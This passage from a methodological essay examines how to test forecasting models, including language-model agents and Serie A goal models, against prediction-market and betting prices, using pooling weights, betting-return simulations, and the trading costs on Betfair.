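Language-model forecasters have produced a similar result on an even smaller sample. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested agents built on eight models with 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The agents could search an archive of older news and a filtered version of the web that excluded prediction-market sites and any pages that a separate model judged to contain later information. For 54 of the questions, the researchers could compare the forecasts with Polymarket's price from less than a minute before the cutoff.

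The scores here are Brier Index values, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. A constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. With both sources available, six of the eight agents scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, and the best three beat the market. Without search, all eight scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points.

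The study gives no intervals for the comparison with Polymarket, but their width can be estimated from its other results. In comparisons of the same agent using web search and using the archive, on 233 questions, the 95% intervals extended 1.2 to 2.6 points either side of the estimate. With 54 questions, similar intervals would extend about 2.5 to 5.4 points. The intervals for the Polymarket comparison may be wider still, because an agent's forecasts probably differ more from the market's than from its own forecasts with another source. The best agent's lead of 2.7 points could easily be chance, especially since it is the largest of eight.

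The market was also a weaker standard than Betfair's Premier League prices. Of the 54 questions, 33 came directly from Polymarket, and half of those markets had less than about $10,400 in total trading, with the smallest at $732. The researchers matched each of the other 21 questions to a Polymarket contract on the same event, but for 19 of them the contract used a different source to settle the bet or a different rule for postponements. In those cases the price was a forecast of a slightly different event, which puts the market at a disadvantage.

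The theoretical case for expecting the agents to trail the market, however, is weaker than it was for the football model. The agents did their own research instead of transforming a market price, so they could have found something that traders in a thin market had missed. A tie that held up over many more questions would therefore be better evidence of forecasting skill than the fitted football model's tie at kick-off. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found language models trailing liquid markets, so the amount of trading may explain part of the difference between those results and this tie.

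If the interval on 54 questions extends four points on either side, about 240 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points. The researchers have already built a set of 300 Polymarket questions posed in March 2026, with at most one per event, but they report only the models' scores on it. Adding the market's price for each question and running the current agents on the same set would provide a much better test. Reporting results separately by trading volume would also show whether the agents can match heavily traded markets or only lightly traded ones.

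## Testing whether a model knows something the price does not

A model can score worse than the market and still contain information that the price lacks. A model based only on the weather would forecast football badly, but combining it with the price could improve the forecast if traders ignored the weather. Comparing the average scores of the model and the market would not reveal this. A modeller can test for such information by checking whether the combined forecasts beat the market's alone, or whether betting on the model when the two disagree makes a profit.

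### Combining the model with the market

Let mᵢ be the market's probability for outcome i and sᵢ the model's. The logarithmic pool multiplies them together after raising each to a power:

pᵢ = mᵢ^(1−w) sᵢ^w / Σⱼ mⱼ^(1−w) sⱼ^w

The division makes the probabilities sum to one. A pooling weight w of zero leaves the market's forecast unchanged, and a weight of one replaces it with the model's. The modeller chooses the w that gives the lowest log loss on past matches, then scores the combined forecast on later ones.

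Suppose a model is less confident than Betfair about Germany beating Italy, and past matches gave it a weight of 0.25. For Germany, the formula gives 0.514^0.75 × 0.45^0.25 = 0.497. The three results of this step sum to 0.998, so the final division changes little:

| | Germany | Draw | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 51.4% | 25.5% | 23.1% |
| Model | 45.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Before division | 0.497 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
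| Pool | 49.8% | 25.9% | 24.3% |

A weighted average, called a linear pool, would give almost the same answer here. The linear and logarithmic pools differ more for unlikely events. If the market gives a yes-or-no event a 1% chance and the model gives it 10%, a weight of 0.25 on the model produces 1.8% with the logarithmic pool and 3.3% with the linear one.

#### What the weight measures

The best weight depends on how large the two forecasters' errors are and how much they overlap. Let a be the market's typical distance from the true probability, b the model's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If neither forecaster is biased, the linear pool has the lowest expected squared error when

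w = (a² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

Suppose the market is typically wrong by three percentage points and the model by six. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the model is 0.2, and the pool's typical error is 2.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight falls to zero. This happens when a model has only part of the market's information, because its errors then include the market's errors plus some of its own. Such a model may still forecast well, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the price.

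The improvement from pooling can be hard to detect. Reducing the typical error from 3.0 to 2.7 points improves the Brier score of a yes-or-no event by only 0.00018. For events near 50%, a test would need about 44,000 independent results to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

### Nineteen seasons of Serie A

Pitcan applied the logarithmic pool to 7,220 Serie A matches, covering every season from 2007–08 to 2025–26. He chose the weight using 2,280 matches from 2013 to 2019 and tested it on the 2,660 matches that followed. On the test matches, his Dixon–Coles goal model was less accurate than the closing price, with an RPS of 0.1972 against 0.1905.

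The model's pooling weight was 0.000, so the combined forecast was the same as the market's. An optimiser can stop at the edge of the permitted range by mistake, so Pitcan also calculated the log loss for every weight between zero and one. The loss rose steadily with the model's weight in both the earlier matches and the test matches, so zero was the best weight even on the test data.

#### A second model, based on shots

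Goals are rare, so a team's recent goals partly reflect luck. To see whether this luck explained the result, Pitcan fitted a similar model to shots on target. He converted expected shots into expected goals by multiplying by about 0.31 for home teams and 0.32 for away teams. He used the same rates for every club, so the model ignored differences in finishing between clubs.

The shots model was less accurate than the goal model, with an RPS of 0.2001. It still received a weight of 0.35 when the two were combined, so shots contained information that past goals did not. When the shots model was combined with the market forecast, its weight was 0.000. In a combination of all three forecasts, the market received all the weight.

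The result for shots makes the zero weights more convincing because it shows that the method can detect useful information in a less accurate forecast. The most likely explanation is that the people who set Serie A prices and bet at them already use both goals and shots.

#### How firm is the zero?

Pitcan's pool requires its two exponents to sum to one, which puts the goal model at a disadvantage. The market's home-win probabilities were already slightly too cautious, and the model's, although better calibrated, stayed even closer to the average. Any positive weight on the model therefore makes the combined forecast more cautious still, which could hide a small amount of useful information in the model.

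When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best weight for the model on the earlier matches was −0.225. This raises the market's probabilities to the power 1.225 and divides them by the model's probabilities to the power 0.225, which makes the forecast more extreme. He interprets this as a correction to the market's confidence. On the test matches, it improved log loss by 0.0006 (95% interval −0.0011 to 0.0023), so the improvement may not be real.

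A better test would give the market its own exponent:

pᵢ ∝ mᵢ^β sᵢ^w

The modeller would first fit β with w at zero, to correct the market's confidence, and then check whether adding the model improves the score further. The interval for the negative weight's effect implies that 2,660 matches are enough to estimate the best weight only to within about 0.2 either way.

The study covers one league and uses bookmakers' closing prices, not an exchange's. A model might add more in smaller leagues, where there is less betting. Neither model had data on injuries, suspensions or rest, which Pitcan considers the most likely source of any remaining advantage. The closing price also reflects the announced line-ups, so a model that adds nothing to it might still add something to a price from several days earlier.

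#### A use for a model with no weight

Pitcan used the goal model to calculate how much each match affected a club's chance of avoiding relegation, a figure the betting market did not quote. On 1 March 2026, Fiorentina were 16th in Serie A with twelve matches left. He simulated the rest of the season 20,000 times and compared the club's chance of staying up after winning and after losing each match. The difference was 7.3 percentage points for the away match against Lecce, a relegation rival, and 3.3 for the home match against Inter, who went on to win the league. A club deciding when to rest a tired player could use these figures.

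The simulation needs probabilities that are right on average, and the model's calibration suggests it can provide them. Replacing the model's forecasts for the next round with market prices would probably improve the simulation's results, but prices for matches two months away are often unavailable.

### Language models beside a market price

Language models have had more success than the Serie A models at improving on a price, mostly in markets with less trading. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which a language model searches the news and makes ten forecasts for each question. The system then combines and recalibrates them. The researchers combined the system's forecast with the market price in a linear pool, choosing the weights that minimized the Brier score. They scored each question using weights fitted on all the others.

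| Questions | Market | System | Weight on system (95% interval) | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) | 0.079 |
| Liquid prediction markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.106 |

In the liquid markets, the system was clearly worse than the price, yet it received a third of the weight in the pool, and the pool beat both. When the weights are optimal, the pool's improvement in Brier score over the price equals the average squared gap between the two. A gain of 0.005 therefore implies a typical gap of about seven percentage points. These prices seem to have contained much larger errors than prices in a busy football market probably do.

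On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the researchers concluded that the price added nothing to the system's forecasts. But the system's score of 0.075 matches that of the version that was given the price. If they pooled that version, its forecasts already reflected the price, and the weight of 0.87 doesn't show that the system could replace the market. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, still better than the market.

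Leaked results are a particular danger in a pooling test, because an article that reveals the outcome gives the model information that an earlier price could not reflect. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on the ForecastBench questions most suspected of leakage, its score worsened by only 0.0007. Leakage on that scale would be too small to explain the gain on liquid markets, but they ran this check on a different set of questions.

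#### Thin markets and busy markets

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested more directly how the value of a language model's forecast depends on the forecast it is combined with. They used 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from prediction markets, groups of forecasters or statistical models. Four open-weight models from the gpt-oss and Llama families answered each question without searching the web or seeing the existing forecast.

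The researchers went through the questions in time order and fitted the weights only on outcomes already known. The weights summed to one but could be negative. Each source of forecasts had its own weights, which stayed close to the overall ones until enough of that source's questions had closed. The researchers also recalibrated the existing forecasts before measuring any improvement, because a pool can otherwise seem to add information when it is only correcting a known bias in the price.

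The best language model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the recalibrated forecasts' 0.0757. Adding all four models to the recalibrated forecasts still improved the score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Most of the improvement was on Manifold, where people bet play money and the score went from 0.0731 to 0.0694. On Polymarket, it went from 0.0601 to 0.0597, and the interval for that change included zero.

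The same pattern appeared within sources. The language models had a combined weight of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The simplest interpretation is that a larger crowd has already found most of the information a language model has. However, busy markets may also cover different events, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of participation.

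On a later set of 1,173 questions that the researchers had kept separate, the improvement was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025. Its interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the first result. There is also some risk that the models had seen outcomes in training. The researchers required each model's stated knowledge cutoff to fall at least 31 days before the forecast date, but stated cutoffs can be wrong.

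These models are weaker than today's best, and they might have done better if they had searched for news. Better models will not necessarily get higher weights, though, because traders can use them too.

#### Showing the price to the model

A system can also combine the two sources by including the market price in the language model's prompt. Tiwari and colleagues found that this reduced the largest improvement in Brier score that pooling could achieve from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A model that has seen the price tends to move its forecast towards it, which leaves less independent information for pooling to use.

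Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, reached a more favourable conclusion about showing the model the price. They studied markets on whether a company would mention a particular word during an earnings call. Asking the model to treat the price as a starting point to evaluate made its forecasts better calibrated, and combining those forecasts with the price improved them further.

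The two findings are compatible. Giving a model the price can improve its own forecast while reducing what that forecast adds to a pool. Hiding the price and combining the forecasts afterwards is a cleaner test of whether the model has new information.

#### Early prices and late prices

The best weight may also change during a market's life. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten language models with prices at five stages of 150 Kalshi markets. The models could search the web but did not see the price. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after opening and 83% higher just before closing.

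The models also did better relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Claude's Brier score was 30% lower than the market's when the price was within ten percentage points of 50%, but 69% higher when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

These figures have no confidence intervals, and half of the markets had less than about $35,000 in trading. The search tool relied on date filters, which Tao and colleagues found could let through pages revealing the answer. Such leaks could produce this pattern, because they would help a model most when the market was new or undecided. But leaks can't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-5.2 beat the newly opened markets by 12.5% without searching.

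The researchers did not pool the models' forecasts with the price, but their results suggest trying one weight for new or lightly traded markets and another for busy markets close to resolution, if there are enough past questions to fit both.

### Betting on the disagreement

A betting test backs any outcome that would be profitable on average if the model's probabilities were correct. If the model gives an outcome probability p and the decimal odds are o, the expected profit per unit staked is po − 1. For example, if a model gives Italy a 26% chance and the odds are 4.3, the expected profit is 0.26 × 4.3 − 1, or 11.8% of the stake.

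The result depends on how much the bettor stakes. The Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth if the probabilities are right, stakes a fraction

(po − 1) / (o − 1)

of the bettor's money. For Italy, that is 3.6%. Fixed-payout staking instead bets 1/o units, so every winning bet returns one unit. That is 0.233 units on Italy.

Clegg and colleagues simulated both rules on the 280 Premier League matches from their forecasting study, in which Betfair's in-play prices were more accurate than every model. At each minute, the models could back a home win, a draw or an away win at Betfair's odds. The returns below are after a 2% commission on net winnings in each match:

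| Model | Kelly stakes | Fixed payout |
|---|---|---|
| Birth process | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Weibull, fitted to kick-off prices | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Poisson | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Cox process | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| Weibull, past results and shots | −1.9% | 1.0% |

The fitted Weibull model placed 37,467 bets, but they were not independent. It averaged 134 bets per match, most of them on the same few disagreements with the market. When the researchers resampled whole matches, the 95% interval for its 1.0% return under Kelly staking was −3.8% to 5.9%. If the true return were 1.0%, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 13,400 matches, or 35 seasons.

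The profit also came from very few matches. Removing the two most profitable ones turned the Kelly return negative, and removing the top six did the same for fixed payouts. About half of the bets were placed when the scores were level, and these lost money overall. The profit came from bets placed when the home team was behind, mostly on the away team, in a season with unusually many away wins. A season with more home comebacks could have reversed the result.

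The birth process earned the most despite being one of the least accurate models. This could be luck, because its lead over the fitted Weibull model was much smaller than the uncertainty in the Weibull model's return. Returns also depend on the staking rule. With the same forecasts, a change of rule turned a 1.9% loss for the last model in the table into a 1.0% profit.

### How an inaccurate model can make money

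A poor forecaster can profit even without luck, because a bettor can choose which odds to accept, while a bookmaker has to offer odds on every outcome. In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) used theory, simulations and data from three sports to show that a model can earn positive returns without being more accurate than the market.

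Suppose the home side's true chance is 50% in each of two contests that cannot end in a draw. Market prices include no margin and imply a 55% chance for the home side in the first contest and 45% in the second. A model's forecasts are 40% and 60%, so its errors are twice as large as the market's. A bettor who follows the model backs the away side in the first contest and the home side in the second, both at odds of 1/0.45, or 2.22. Each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so the average profit is 11% of the stake.

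Now suppose the model's forecasts are 60% and 40% instead. They are exactly as inaccurate as before, but their errors are now in the same direction as the market's. A bettor who follows them backs the home side first and the away side second, both at odds of 1.82, and loses 9% on average.

Although the original model had beaten the market, its own odds could also lose money. If the odds were set using the model's probabilities of 40% and 60%, someone betting according to the market's probabilities would make an average profit of 25%. Wunderlich and Memmert call this the profitability paradox, where two forecasters can each profit from the other's odds.

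Wunderlich's doctoral thesis describes the simulations in more detail. When the bettor and bookmaker were equally accurate, the bettor's returns fell as the correlation between their errors rose. Returns were higher when both made larger errors, because the bookmaker's mistakes created more opportunities. A more accurate model still earned more if nothing else changed.

#### How pooling and betting are related

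Pooling the model's forecast with the price can detect the same advantage that betting does, so these examples don't show that betting is a better test than accuracy. In the profitable case above, a weight of one third on the model combines a price of 55% and a forecast of 40% into exactly 50%, and does the same for a price of 45% and a forecast of 60%.

The connection is exact for one kind of bettor. Suppose a contract costs m and pays y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor whose model says s buys s − m contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. The profit is

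(s − m)(y − m)

Tiwari and colleagues show that the weight that minimizes squared error is the average of this quantity divided by the average of (s − m)². The weight is therefore positive exactly when this bettor profits before costs.

Pooling is usually the better test of information, because it doesn't require a choice of staking rule and it produces a better forecast. Pooling the in-play forecasts with Betfair's prices, minute by minute, would show whether the birth process contains information missing from those prices. Betting instead tests whether an advantage is large enough to exceed the cost of trading.

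#### Training a model to disagree

Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, use a training objective that rewards a model for accuracy and for having errors that are less correlated with the market's. They argue that a trader can profit this way even with less information than the market and worse forecasts overall. Clegg and colleagues report that a later version of the study found systematic profits in betting on NBA basketball.

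The method requires the market to make errors that the model can avoid. Betting on random numbers wins nothing on average against efficient prices, even though random numbers are also uncorrelated with the market's errors. The theoretical analysis mostly leaves out the bookmaker's margin, so a real advantage would have to be large enough to cover it. A model trained this way would be useful to a forecaster mainly as an addition to the price, since its own probabilities would be deliberately less accurate.

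#### Profits from chance

Random bets can produce impressive returns in small samples. Wunderlich placed random bets on women's tennis matches to see how often they would appear successful. A 10% profit over 100 bets, or 15% over 50, was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Longshots make the problem worse, because one unlikely winner can pay for many losses.

Chance also helps explain why researchers keep finding profitable patterns that later vanish, such as those Winkelmann and colleagues found in single seasons of football odds. An earlier version of their work, *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (2020), reports that the number of apparently inefficient periods over 14 seasons was barely higher than would be expected in an efficient market. A researcher who tries several models and staking rules on one season is even more likely to find a profit that is due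 to chance.

Differences in staking can also create large gaps in returns between similar forecasters. The World Cup agents studied by Ding and colleagues had returns from −18% to +10%, although they nearly always chose the same most likely result.

### What a real bettor would pay

A simulated profit assumes that the bettor could have traded at the recorded price. Clegg and colleagues used last traded prices, which may not have been available to bet at, especially around goals. If a model's inputs include a goal but the last trade happened before it, the simulation will show apparent bargains that no bettor could have taken.

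Even in a quiet moment, the last trade may have been at better odds than a bettor can get immediately. In the Germany–Italy market, moving from the midpoint to the back odds lowers the average payout by about 0.8%. If the in-play simulation's last trades were near the midpoint on average, a similar reduction would remove most of its 1.0% return. The true cost could be higher, because using a model to select bets with generous odds will tend to pick out trades made at the better of the back and lay odds.

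Commission raises the break-even point further. At odds of 4.3, a back bet on Italy has to win 23.3% of the time to break even without commission and 23.6% with 2% commission. A very successful bettor would also pay Betfair's Expert Fee of up to 40%.

#### Accepting offers or posting them

Whelan measured Betfair customers' returns on bets placed just before kick-off. He matched trades with the offers on screen to work out who had posted each bet and who had accepted it. Across 902,568 bets on match results, customers who accepted offers lost an average of 2.5% after commission, while those who posted them made 0.6%.

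By these figures, a model that bets by accepting offers has to do roughly 2.5 percentage points better than the average accepted bet to break even. The required advantage is larger for longshots, where people who accept offers lose the most.

The 0.6% average includes only offers that somebody accepted, so posting offers may have less of an advantage than it appears to. Whelan warns that a new bettor's worst offers may be the most likely to be accepted, while the better ones wait behind other people's in the queue. For example, an offer to back Italy at 4.4 becomes a bad bet if their striker gets injured in the warm-up, and other customers may accept it before the bettor can cancel. A realistic simulation has to account for both the offers that nobody accepts and the late news that turns others into bad bets.

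The average return is also small compared with the variation between bets. Whelan reports a standard deviation of 198% for the return on a posted bet, so an 80% chance of detecting a true return of 0.6% would require roughly 850,000 independent bets.

#### Small sums at the best price

A bettor who profits from small stakes may not profit from larger ones. With only £135 on offer to back Italy at 4.3, a bettor with a 1% advantage at those odds could expect to make £1.35 by taking all of it. To bet more, they would have to accept 4.2 or wait for a new offer. Odds of 4.2 pay 2.3% less, which would turn the 1% advantage into an expected loss.

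The in-play simulation has no such limit. It starts every bet with the same imaginary bankroll and assumes that the full stake is matched at the recorded price. Stakes a hundred times larger would give the same percentage return in the simulation, but on the exchange they would use up the best offers and move the price.

A more realistic simulation would use the offers available a few seconds after each forecast and cap each stake at the amount offered. It would count a posted offer as matched only if later trades had used up the money ahead of it in the queue. Wunderlich also recommends reporting how likely a return is to arise by chance. Simulating thousands of sets of random bets on the same matches, each with the same number of bets and similar odds, would give an estimate of that probability.
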